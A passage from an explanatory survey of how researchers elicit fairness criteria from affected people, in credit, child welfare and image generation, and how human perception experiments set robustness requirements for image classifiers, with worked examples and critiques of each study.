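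Ali and colleagues ran the first test of metric elicitation with people, using the simple version without groups. Ten participants aged 25 to 28 compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer, using flow charts and bar charts of the results for 100 patients. After the search finished, each participant answered 15 more random comparisons without knowing that these were a check. The formula recovered for each participant predicted between 73% and 100% of these answers, and more than 85% for nine of the ten participants.

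All ten gave more weight to detecting cancer than to reassuring healthy patients, but the difference varied widely. The lowest recovered weights on detecting cancer imply that a missed cancer is about twice as bad as a false alarm, and the highest that it is 31 times as bad. The high estimates are imprecise because the search stops once it has narrowed the weight to a range about 0.03 wide. If the reported weight on healthy patients is 0.031, the true weight could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.047, and the ratio anywhere from 63 to 20.

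Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for their high agreement rates. Since every participant leaned the same way, one person's formula might have predicted another's answers nearly as well. The interviews afterwards provide better evidence for asking about examples. When asked directly how much worse a missed cancer was, no participant could answer with full confidence, and they agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier. They also wanted to see the share of cancers detected, not just the number, and a description of how each mistake would affect the patient.

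### What each method can and cannot detect

| Method | What people judge | What the researcher learns | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Which of two algorithms is more discriminatory | Which of the listed definitions fits best | Definitions not on the list, and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Saxena and colleagues | Ways to divide a loan | Which divisions people find fair, and whether race or gender changes this | Error rates across groups |
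| Jung and colleagues | Whether two people should get the same treatment | Constraints on specific pairs | Concerns about a whole group's results |
| Hiranandani and colleagues | Which of two classifiers has better error rates | The weights on errors and on gaps between groups | Demographic parity, and reasons that concern individuals |

A respondent who thinks a bank should ignore career breaks for childcare can express this through judgements about pairs, by demanding equal treatment for two applicants who differ only in such a break. The experiment by Srivastava and colleagues would miss this view, because neither its pictures nor its error rates show career histories. Judgements about pairs will not reveal a demand that the bank approve equal shares of men and women, because no single pair of applicants can violate it. However, Jung and colleagues note that their algorithm can enforce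 a group definition alongside the pairs if someone supplies one.

Metric elicitation can't represent that respondent's view. In the lending example both groups have the same error rates, so the fairness part of the formula is zero whatever the weights, even though the lender approves 62% of one group and 41% of the other. The method therefore excludes the definition that matched most participants' judgements in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. A developer who used it on those participants would still get a set of weights, and would need extra comparisons like those of Ali and colleagues to find out that the formula was wrong.

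The formula also treats a gap of a given size as equally bad whichever group it harms. In Saxena and colleagues' study, however, participants' ratings depended on whether the stronger applicant was black or white. The generalized entropy index has the same limitation, because swapping the groups' rates leaves it unchanged.

The methods also differ in how far they determine the tolerance, meaning how large a violation is acceptable. Finding which of four definitions best fits people's judgements sets no such limit. Jung and colleagues leave the limits, γ and η, to the researcher. Metric elicitation comes closest to setting a limit, because λ measures how much accuracy a person would give up to narrow a gap. But λ doesn't set a maximum gap, since a person with a given λ would accept a large gap if closing it caused enough errors, and would reject a small one if closing it caused no more errors.

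## Asking people to select or write their own criteria

Some researchers explain the definitions and ask people to choose among them or write their own. They do this because someone who only compares examples never learns which definition the researcher inferred from the answers, and so can't object if it is wrong. Explaining the definitions takes longer and depends on how well people understand the explanations, but it lets them give reasons and ask for something that isn't on the list.

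### Explaining the definitions to parents and social workers

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports suspected child abuse, hotline staff decide whether to investigate. Since 2016 they have had the help of a model that scores the child's risk. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, built an interface for examining a model of this kind without technical training. It contained synthetic records that imitated the county's confidential ones, and the researchers simplified the score to high or low risk. Participants could look at the model in three ways:

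- The case view puts two cases side by side, with or without the model's predictions.
- The similarity view arranges all the other cases by their distance from a chosen one. The distance is √Σwᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)², where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two cases' values for feature i and the participant sets the weight wᵢ. A participant who gives race a weight of zero makes two cases that differ only in race identical. This hands participants the measure of similarity that Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to provide.
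- The group view charts the model's error rates and other results for any groups the participant defines.

Twelve people used the interface over video calls of about 90 minutes, thinking aloud while a researcher asked questions. Eight were social work students, five of whom had worked as social workers, and four were parents. The participants first judged 14 fixed pairs of cases without seeing predictions. They also looked at pictures that explained demographic parity and equalized odds, then said whether a fair model should meet each of three conditions for five features. Later they examined random pairs with predictions, set their own similarity weights and explored the group charts.

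The table shows how many of the 12 supported each condition for three of the features, and the share of "yes" answers across all five.

| Condition | Victim's age | Victim's gender | Family's race | All five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model should not use the feature | 2 | 6 | 6 | 42% |
| Demographic parity | 3 | 7 | 6 | 43% |
| Equalized odds | 8 | 8 | 8 | 67% |

The evidence of a preference for equalized odds is weaker than the percentages suggest. The percentages are based on 60 answers, but each person gave the same answer about equalized odds for every feature, so the result is eight people against four. If all twelve had chosen by tossing a coin, at least eight would have favored equalized odds about 19% of the time.

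Participants' reasons are more informative than the totals. Several rejected demographic parity for age because they expected younger children, who can't describe what is happening to them, to be at higher risk. One participant wanted the model to ignore race to keep out racism, while another wanted it to use race to counteract racism.

The interviews also showed that people had understood the questions differently. Some thought the researchers were asking whether equal rates would be enough to make a model fair, some whether equal rates were necessary, and some whether anyone should force a model to have them. One social work student rejected equalized odds because she didn't want developers to make the model less accurate for one group. Another also opposed lowering accuracy but endorsed equalized odds, so a yes-or-no questionnaire would have recorded the two as disagreeing.

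Srivastava and colleagues had found that demographic parity matched most people's judgements. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their own results differed because the setting and participants were different. The list of definitions may also have mattered, since the earlier experiments did not include equalized odds.

Participants agreed even less about individual cases. For each of the 14 pairs, they could put one case first, give both equal priority, or decline to answer. They were unanimous about only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. At least ten agreed on five pairs, and on three pairs no answer had a majority. When two cases differed only in the victim's age, six participants put the younger child first and five wanted equal priority. A developer who turned these answers into constraints, as Jung and colleagues do, would have to satisfy people whose answers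 conflict.

Participants found it hard to judge pairs of cases that differed in many ways. One participant counted the features in favour of each case. Others called a prediction unfair because they thought it was wrong about that child, without comparing the child to anyone else. Their complaint was about accuracy, and no definition that compares groups or individuals would capture it.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview children or parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system. The study therefore shows that people can discuss these definitions, but it does not show which ones the most affected families would choose.

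### Choosing features, definitions and tolerances

Cheng and colleagues chose the features and the conditions themselves. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let participants choose both and also asked them how large a violation they would accept. The researchers recruited 30 people without AI training, mostly in their twenties and thirties, for individual in-person sessions of about 110 minutes.

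The participants examined a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. The researchers had trained it on the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 records with 20 features each, and it was right about 76% of the 200 applicants in the test set. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and converts the total into a probability. Nobody told the participants how the model would rate them personally, so that their own result would not bias their answers. Each session had three tasks:

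1. Participants selected the features they considered crucial for assessing fairness and ranked them. They could look at individual applicants, at the influence of each feature on the model, and at how the features were related. This took about 20 minutes.
2. For each feature, they chose one of eight definitions or described their own, and then set a tolerance between 0% and 100%. This took about 55 minutes.
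3. The researcher explained that definitions can conflict and let them change their ranking. This took about 10 minutes.

The eight definitions included demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and the simple version of counterfactual fairness. Another required only equal false positive rates. The remaining two were less familiar. Consistency is a form of individual fairness that compares each applicant's prediction with the average for the five most similar applicants. Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates among people who share some relevant characteristic, such as time in their current job. The prototype displayed these results for the test set:

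| Time in current job | Men rated good | Women rated good |
|---|---|---|
| More than four years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| One to four years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Less than one year, or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Everyone | 124 of 145 (86%) | 46 of 55 (84%) |

Women do about as well as men or better in each category, but slightly worse overall, because fewer of them have been in their jobs for more than four years. Demographic parity depends only on the last row, but someone who thinks a lender may reward job stability would look at the other three rows.

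Luo and colleagues analysed the answers of 26 of their 30 participants. The other four thought a fair model would use only features showing whether a person could afford the loan. The researchers excluded their data because the prototype could test a model's outcomes but not its choice of inputs. For the same reason, they excluded some answers from three others who wanted to remove certain features from the model.

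The 26 participants selected about six features each, ranging from one to 11. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 participants each, followed by age with 20. Specialists who use this dataset usually examine only those three. But 15 participants also selected whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 selected the number of dependants, and 10 selected the purpose of the loan. Participants often chose a feature because they thought it irrelevant to repayment, and one called the question about telephones "nonsense".

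The participants paired a feature with a definition 128 times in total. The last column of the table shows how many of them chose each definition at least once, counted from their individual results.

| Definition | Pairings | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness (simple version) | 31 | 13 |
| Custom | 28 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 |
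| Consistency | 18 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 |
| Equal false positive rates only | 2 | 2 |
| Predictive parity | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

Conditional statistical parity had fewer pairings than equal opportunity, but more people chose it. Two participants made 14 of the 20 choices of equal opportunity. Most of the custom criteria combined existing definitions. Two participants asked for equal opportunity together with a condition on the true negative rate, which is the share of bad-credit applicants whom the model correctly rates as bad. If they meant that this rate should be equal across groups, they had described equalized odds, which was already one of the options.

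Nobody chose demographic parity, which had fitted the answers of 80% of participants in the crime experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. The order of the tasks may partly explain this. Someone who has just selected telephones as something that shouldn't matter will naturally want a test that changes only the telephone entry, as counterfactual fairness does. The prototype also described each definition's limitations, which participants in the earlier experiment did not see.

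Twenty of the 26 participants in Luo and colleagues' study used different definitions for different features. For example, one chose equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender, consistency for credit history and a custom criterion for the purpose of the loan. Cheng and colleagues' participants varied much less, giving the same answer for about 88% of the features. But Cheng and colleagues asked about the same three conditions each time, whereas Luo and colleagues offered a long list of options for each feature, which may have encouraged people to vary their choices. Even so, a developer who asks for one favourite definition could miss distinctions that people would make if given the chance.

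The tolerances for the most common pairings were low:

| Feature and definition | People | Average tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Age, counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6.00% |
| Telephone, counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Dependants, conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.50% |
| Foreign-worker status, equalized odds | 5 | 3.20% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that participants were stricter than AI specialists, who often allow a deviation of 10% or, under the four-fifths rule, 20%. The comparison is loose because the four-fifths rule limits a ratio rather than a difference. A 5% tolerance for counterfactual fairness is different again, since it means that changing the feature may alter the decision for at most one applicant in 20.

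The tolerances also varied a lot. One participant set 0.5% for every feature and another set 20%. The task didn't show how much accuracy the lender would lose by meeting a tolerance, so participants could be strict without weighing that loss. The figures are good evidence that people dislike large gaps, but a developer shouldn't copy them into a specification. Such small tolerances may also be impossible to verify. If the model had rated one more woman in the first row of the employment table as bad, the gap in that row would have risen from 2 points to about 5.

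### Writing new criteria

A second study by largely the same team, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, would have included the participants whom Luo and colleagues set aside. It used the same dataset and type of model, but the researchers began by asking the 18 participants what fairness meant to them, before showing them cards that explained the eight existing definitions. Participants used a prototype to turn their ideas into measurable criteria, or described their ideas aloud or on paper while a researcher helped to structure them.

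They wrote 47 criteria, between one and five each:

| Type of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| An existing definition of fair outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| A combination of existing definitions | 8 | 6 |
| A new definition of fair outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

Of the 15 criteria that used an existing definition, 13 concerned features that the law doesn't protect. For instance, one participant applied equal opportunity to unskilled workers. All eight combinations required every part to hold. This is a strict requirement, because a useful model can't satisfy certain definitions at the same time when base rates differ between groups.

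Half of the new outcome definitions did not involve groups. They used the overall false negative rate, the share of people with good credit whom the model rates as bad. For the lender with groups A and B, this rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The participants wanted to protect people who deserve a loan. However, a lender could get a perfect score by approving everyone, and an overall rate can hide a large gap between groups.

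The other new definitions were closer to existing ones. One participant wanted foreign workers and other applicants to have the same chance of a good rating if they had bad credit and wanted a fairly short loan. As a formula, this is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, L ≤ 24, F = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, L ≤ 24, F = 0),

where Ŷ = 1 is a good rating, Y = 0 means that the person's credit is actually bad, L is the length of the loan in months, and F = 1 means that the person is a foreign worker. This is equality of false positive rates, limited to short loans. The paper's text describes the loans as lasting up to a year, while its formula allows 24 months. Such a slip is easy to make in translation, and the person who proposed the criterion should have a chance to catch it.

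A second example is a rule about the model's inputs. The participant wanted credit history and savings to count, gender and age not to count, and credit history to count the most. With ω for a feature's weight in the logistic regression, the rule becomes

ω(credit history) ≠ 0, ω(savings) ≠ 0, ω(gender) = 0, ω(age) = 0, and

ω(credit history) > ω(f) for every other feature f.

The last condition doesn't quite express what the participant wanted. Recording the length of a loan in years instead of months multiplies that feature's weight by 12, which may break the condition even though no prediction changes. And if credit history has a weight of 1, a feature with a weight of −3 satisfies the condition although it can affect the rating more. A better version would put all features on a common scale and compare the absolute values of their weights.

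Another problem is that the prototype scored criteria about inputs by the percentage of rules the model followed. A model that broke only the rule about gender would score 80% on this example, so the prototype would classify it as fair for anyone with a tolerance of 25%. Few people who forbid the use of gender would want that, so a developer should ask whether each rule is absolute before combining the rules into a score.

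The prototype and the questions probably influenced what people produced. In the study by Luo and colleagues, which asked only about outcomes, seven of 30 participants raised views about which features a model should use. The second study asked an open question and offered tools for writing rules about features, and 12 of 18 participants wrote one. But nine of the 18 asked to exclude a feature from training, which the prototype had no option for, so participants were not only choosing from the options they were given.

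### When leaving out a feature fails

Ten of the 18 rules about inputs excluded features. One participant wanted a model trained without gender, foreign-worker status or telephone registration. Such a rule is easy to state and check, but it doesn't guarantee what most people want from it, because other features can stand in for the excluded ones. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a postcode can stand in for race.

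Suppose a bank has 100 applicants who are foreign workers and 100 who are not. In each group, 80 would repay, and repayment does not depend on how long applicants have lived at their address. In the past, however, loan officers rated all foreign workers as bad risks and everyone else as good risks. Seventy of the foreign workers have lived at their address for less than two years, compared with 20 of the others.

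A developer trains a model on the officers' ratings without telling it who is a foreign worker. The officers rated 70 of the 90 people who moved recently as bad, but only 30 of the other 110, so the model learns to refuse people who moved recently. It approves 30% of foreign workers and 80% of other applicants, even though it satisfies the rule and the groups are equally likely to repay.

The model also passes the simple version of counterfactual fairness, as does any model that ignores the feature. So the most popular definition in the study by Luo and colleagues misses the same problem as the most common rule about inputs in the second study. One participant in the second study avoided this problem for gender by combining counterfactual fairness with demographic parity. The bank's model would fail that combination if it were applied to foreign workers, because 30% and 80% are far apart.

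Some participants were willing to give the model a feature such as gender as long as it didn't contribute to the decision. If the developer forces the feature's weight to be zero throughout training, this is the same as leaving the feature out. But the developer could also train the bank's model with foreign-worker status included and set its weight to zero afterwards. The model would then attribute the officers' low ratings to that status rather than to recent moves, so removing the weight would remove most of the prejudice. The bank can only do this if it records foreign-worker status.

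A participant who wants to exclude a feature should therefore see the resulting approval rates. Some participants already suspected the difficulty. One in the study by Luo and colleagues objected to using length of residence because it would disadvantage immigrants.

### A procedure and what it costs

The credit studies suggest a procedure that a developer could follow:

1. Explain the decision, the features and several definitions in plain language, with pictures.
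2. Let the person explore real cases and the model's predictions.
3. Ask what they think is fair in their own words, and then help them select or write a criterion and set a tolerance.
4. Compute the result for the model while they watch.
5. Let them revise the criterion.

For instance, a loan applicant might say that people who would repay should have the same chance of approval in groups A and B. The lender meets this criterion, called equal opportunity, because it approves 90% of the applicants who would repay in each group. The facilitator then shows the applicant that the lender approves 62% of all applicants in group A and 41% in group B. The applicant might accept this gap, since a smaller share of group B would repay, or might decide that equal opportunity isn't enough. Either way, the applicant's final answer now takes the gap in approval rates into account.

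Steps 3 and 4 are best kept in that order. Luo and colleagues displayed the model's results while participants set tolerances. Someone who sees a gap of 4% may choose a tolerance of 5% to make the model pass, or 3% to make it fail. Asking for the tolerance first helps participants set a general standard rather than judge one model.

The results shown to participants must also come from real data. When a participant in the second study defined a group that had no members in the data, the researchers generated artificial applicants to fill it. This kept the session going, but the participant then decided whether to revise a criterion partly on the basis of these artificial applicants. It would be better to tell the participant that the question can't be answered from the data.

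The main drawback is the time required. Sessions in the three studies lasted about 90, 95 and 110 minutes, each with one participant and at least one researcher. At 110 minutes each, sessions with 200 loan applicants would take about 367 hours, not counting transcription and analysis. Group sessions, such as the negotiations in the EARN Fairness framework, spread some of this work over several participants but add other problems.

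The task is also tiring. Nine of the 26 participants analysed by Luo and colleagues said that understanding the definitions took a lot of time and effort, and the prototype's average usability score was 62 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68. The participants had selected about 160 features in the first task, so around a fifth never received a definition. In the second study, people rated the overall workload at only 7 out of 21, but the mental demand at 12. They averaged 89% on a quiz about the concepts afterwards, so the effort seems to have helped them understand.

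Facilitators can also influence the answers. A researcher who turns "treat similar people the same" into a formula decides what "similar" means unless the participant does. In the second study, participants reviewed and confirmed the researchers' formulas. This is a useful safeguard, but a tired participant may agree to a formula they only half understand. A developer could have two people translate the same statement separately and show the participant where their formulas differ.

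The samples of 12, 26 and 18 people are too small to estimate what the public wants. They are also unusual, because the researchers recruited largely through universities, and 11 of the 18 people in the second study had a master's degree. Interviews like these are better for discovering criteria that a larger survey should include.

### Criteria for generated images

A lender can compare a model's predictions with records of who repaid. Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, usually have no such record, so someone must first say what a good output is. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) recommends that the designers of existing measures check their assumptions with the communities affected and disclose whether the measures capture those communities' concerns. Other researchers have asked communities to define the measures themselves.

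In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu to learn what makes an image of a culturally important object appropriate. For each community, they picked two objects that image generators might get wrong. These included a guide cane, a braille notetaker and the long snake boats that race at festivals in Kerala.

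In hour-long online workshops, community members described how images should and should not show each object, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a rubric, a written list of criteria. They then tried having a multimodal language model, which can process both images and text, score new images against the rubric. Separating the writing of the rubric from the scoring lets people debate what counts as a good image without knowing how the software will measure it. It also means a rubric can be sound even if the model applies it badly, and Johnson and colleagues found several limitations in using such models as judges.

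Members of the research team who belonged to each community, rather than the participants, chose the objects. The researchers treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shares their identity. A rubric for guide canes also does not assess whether a generator shows blind people at work or only being helped across a road.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) observes that text rubrics are hard to produce for many communities because researchers often have to translate what the communities know. It describes how three disability organizations, two in Kenya and one in the US, defined good representation through examples instead. Each had assembled a library of 400 photographs with written descriptions, sorted by themes such as education and employment. The Kenyan organization of people with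 vision impairments wanted images that showed braille displays accurately, but also images of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless.

The researchers drew 100 descriptions from each library and gave them to three image generators, which produced 300 images per community. A leader chosen by each community rated its images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict those ratings. They had considered asking leaders to compare pairs of images, but the leaders found it hard to compare different kinds of failure. The leaders also couldn't consistently separate how well an image represented people from how well the generator had drawn it, so a single overall rating worked better than separate scores.

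The trained models matched the leaders' ratings of held-out images significantly better than standard image measures did. Performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, and the model was unreliable for one community that supplied fewer. Providing 300 ratings is a modest amount of work for a measure that developers can apply to any number of new images.

However, the ratings for each community came from one person, its leader. The leaders had spent a long time building agreement with other members about the photographs, which gives them some authority to speak for the group. The test shows that a model can predict a leader's ratings, but it doesn't show whether other members would give the same ones. The researchers also removed the most offensive images, such as those with deformed bodies, to spare the leaders from seeing them, so the test doesn't show how the models would rate such images.

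A trained model is also harder to question than a rubric. A community member who thinks a rubric overlooks something can propose a new line. With a trained model, the member can only look for images with surprising scores and guess what caused those scores.

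## Setting robustness requirements from human judgement

To require robustness, a developer has to say which changes to an input the model must withstand. Studies of human perception can help, but "perception" can mean either what people are able to see, such as whether they still recognize a car photographed through a frosty windscreen, or what they think a system ought to withstand. A driver in thick fog may be unable to see a cyclist 80 metres ahead and still think a driverless car with radar should detect them.

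Liu and colleagues define robustness by the changes that users "consider should not alter the model's prediction". This definition depends on users' opinions, which surveys and interviews measure. But many of the experiments that could supply a list of such changes are recognition tests, which have right answers and measure how well people see.

### Why small pixel distances fit badly

Many tests of robustness against attackers limit the distance between the pixels of the original image and those of the altered one, without involving any people. A standard limit for colour images is an L∞ distance of 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3%. The assumption is that changes this small never alter what a person sees in the image, so a robust model should ignore them all.

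Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, explains why pixel distance and human judgement differ. People barely notice a slight shift or rotation, but it can produce a large distance. For example, moving a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one square changes every pixel as much as possible, yet the picture looks the same. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what a picture shows, but the distance stays small because the formula treats all pixels alike.

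Experiments support both points. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which none of the usual pixel distances, including L0, L2 and L∞, matched how people perceive small changes. L3, the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes, came closest. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers altered 100 images of handwritten digits while keeping the L0 distance small. At least 70% of raters agreed on a new digit for 55 of the images, and on the original digit for only 34. A model that kept its answer for all 100 images would count as perfectly robust but would be wrong about more than half.

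Colour photographs have the same problem. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) argues that changes within the 8/255 limit can alter the class a person perceives. In those cases, the test counts the model's changed answer as a failure, although a person would change their answer too.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) roughly estimates how often attacks spoil the image itself. After an attack on 10,000 small photographs, the best model misclassified 2,629. The researchers judged 727 of these to be invalid tests, based on answers from three people and GPT-4. Leaving them out raises the model's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. All three people were on the research team, so the exact number is uncertain.

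Some researchers use a perceptual distance, which compares how a neural network represents two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared several networks and found that AlexNet, an older one, tracked human judgements best. But the 2019 study had found that a distance of this type did not fit human perception either. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) found no measure that tolerates shifts, rotations and similar changes as people do. So a perceptual distance may work for noise or blur and still misjudge the change in an image when the camera is tilted.

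### Estimating the range that people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set requirements for large, visible changes to images. Their principle is that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the system's either. To make this testable, they defined a measure of visual change and two formal requirements, then ran an experiment to find how much change people can tolerate.

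Hu and colleagues first chose which kinds of change to study. CV-HAZOP, a safety checklist, lists ways in which light, air, objects and cameras can disrupt computer vision. Of 50 image transformations in two software collections, 45 matched an entry on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously. The researchers used eight. Participants had no say in this choice, so the experiment could measure how much frost people can see through but not whether frost matters to them.

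The measure of visual change between an original image x and an altered image x′ is

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives, with 1 meaning perfect quality. In the paper's examples, a brightened photograph of a car has a Δv of 0.507 and a badly blurred one has a Δv of 0.985. The same software brightness setting can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one, and using Δv avoids this problem.

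The two requirements are:

- Correctness-preservation. The model's accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation. The share of altered images with Δv ≤ t_p for which the model keeps its original answer must be at least the share for barely altered images. A developer can check this without knowing the correct answers.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three photographs and six brightened versions. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six brightened versions. Its accuracy was 33% on both sets, so it met correctness-preservation. Its predictions stayed the same for all three slightly brightened images (100%) but for only five of the six brightened images overall (83%), so it violated prediction-preservation.

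To find t_c and t_p, the researchers recruited about 2,000 crowdworkers. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and then chose "car" or "not car". The short display and the noise limit how long the brain can process the image, which makes the comparison with a model fairer. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image models. For each of the eight transformations, five people judged each image in 1,000 pairs of originals and altered versions, giving 80,000 answers in total.

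The researchers then sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. The limit t_c is the point at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. The limit t_p is the corresponding point for how often people keep the same answer. Values of Δv up to the relevant limit form the human-tolerated range, within which people's recognition does not measurably worsen.

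| Transformation (ImageNet) | Limit for correctness, t_c | Limit for keeping the answer, t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, then, a model's accuracy must not fall when Δv is at most 0.84. When Δv is at most 0.91, the model must change its answers no more often than it does for barely altered images.

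The two limits for contrast are far apart. Accuracy can hold steady while answers change, if about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The study design may also contribute to the gap. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so the researchers had to compare one person's answer about the original with another's about the altered version. The limit t_p therefore reflects disagreement between people as well as the effect of the alteration.

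In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much less detailed, both limits for frost were 0.61. A developer who switches to a camera with lower resolution would therefore need new human data. Hu and colleagues argue that the limits do carry over to new images of the same kind, because two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, gave nearly the same curves as the full set. This is a weak test, since subsets drawn from the full set would resemble it anyway.

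The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. With more participants, the same method would detect smaller drops in accuracy, so the tolerated range would usually shrink even if people's eyesight stayed the same.

### Checking a model against the range

Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. They drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added noise within the human-tolerated range. Accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, a model must satisfy

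drop + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0.

For ResNet50, the left-hand side is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145, so the model fails. It also fails prediction-preservation, where the left-hand side is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The researchers find this unsurprising because the developers had not trained the models on the full range of changes. The strictness of the test could also explain the result. Even a model whose accuracy did not change at all would pass only about one time in 20, when random variation made it look clearly better on the damaged images.

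The researchers' test was easier for people than for models. When setting the range, they assumed that people's accuracy had not dropped unless the data showed that it had, but when testing a model, they assumed that its accuracy had dropped unless the data showed otherwise. Many people would probably fail the models' version of the test.

A developer could fix this by adding a tolerance. If the requirement allowed accuracy to fall by two percentage points, ResNet50 would pass, because 0.0145 is less than 0.02. With a tolerance of one point, it would still fail. The right tolerance depends on how many extra errors are acceptable, which a developer can't determine from a test of eyesight.

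The sizes of the drops are still useful for comparing models. Changing the contrast lowered the accuracy of the seven CIFAR-10 models by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. Checking both requirements also revealed different faults. Under JPEG compression, one model ranked second of seven for staying correct but last for giving the same answers as before compression.

### Comparing models with people at every level of distortion

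A requirement with a single limit does not cover changes beyond that limit. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people and models over the whole range of visual change, from Δv = 0 to Δv = 1. The researchers showed images to 7,718 crowdworkers, again for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among 16 categories. The crowdworkers gave about 70,000 answers for distorted images, which covered 14 kinds of distortion, and about 50,000 for the originals.

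Shen and colleagues plot accuracy against Δv for people and for the model, and calculate two scores from the areas under the curves:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under people's curve)

MRSI = (area by which the model leads) / (area under the model's curve)

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 if the model is at least as accurate as people at every level. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is above 0 if the model is more accurate than people at some level.

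Suppose people are right 90% of the time up to Δv = 0.8 and 40% beyond it, while a model is right 80% of the time up to 0.8 and 60% beyond it. The area under people's curve is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80, and the area under the model's is 0.76. People lead by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 up to Δv = 0.8, so HMRI is 0.90. The model leads by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 beyond it, so MRSI is about 0.05. A plain average would show only that the model is four points worse overall, not that it is more accurate on images with Δv above 0.8.

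In the experiment, none of the 21 models matched people's accuracy at every level of Gaussian noise. The best three were more accurate than people only when Δv was above about 0.85. The gap between models and people was widest for blur. Further training on newly distorted images raised a standard ResNet-50's HMRI for glass blur from 0.57 to 0.77.

The study also showed how existing tests can mislead. ImageNet-C, a common benchmark, applies each distortion at five fixed strengths. Its Gaussian noise images covered only 44% of the range of visual change, and almost none fell below 0.5 on that scale. A model could therefore do badly with light noise and still score well.

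People performed alike under four kinds of noise, and alike under five kinds of blur. A developer could therefore run fewer human experiments by measuring people's limits for one kind of noise and one kind of blur, then reusing those limits for the others. Doing the same for models would be unsafe, because they tended to do better under strong noise when it followed a uniform distribution than when it followed a Gaussian one, a difference that did not affect people.

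More recent work has overturned the general conclusion that people are more robust than models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on web images have already seen plenty of blur and noise. They created six artificial distortions that such models had probably not seen, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures. Nineteen students classified images in 11,400 laboratory trials, with 2.5 seconds to view each image. The best of the 58 models generally matched or beat the best student. The models did much better than people when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the image, but people still did better under the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into vertical lines.

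Models are still vulnerable to some changes to images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that six people stayed above 93% accuracy on images with geometric masks, while several models deteriorated even at the easiest level. The researchers had chosen this mask because it fooled some models especially well, so the result doesn't show how common such weaknesses are. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that vision-language models cope fairly well with many common distortions but are more affected by noise, blur and snow.

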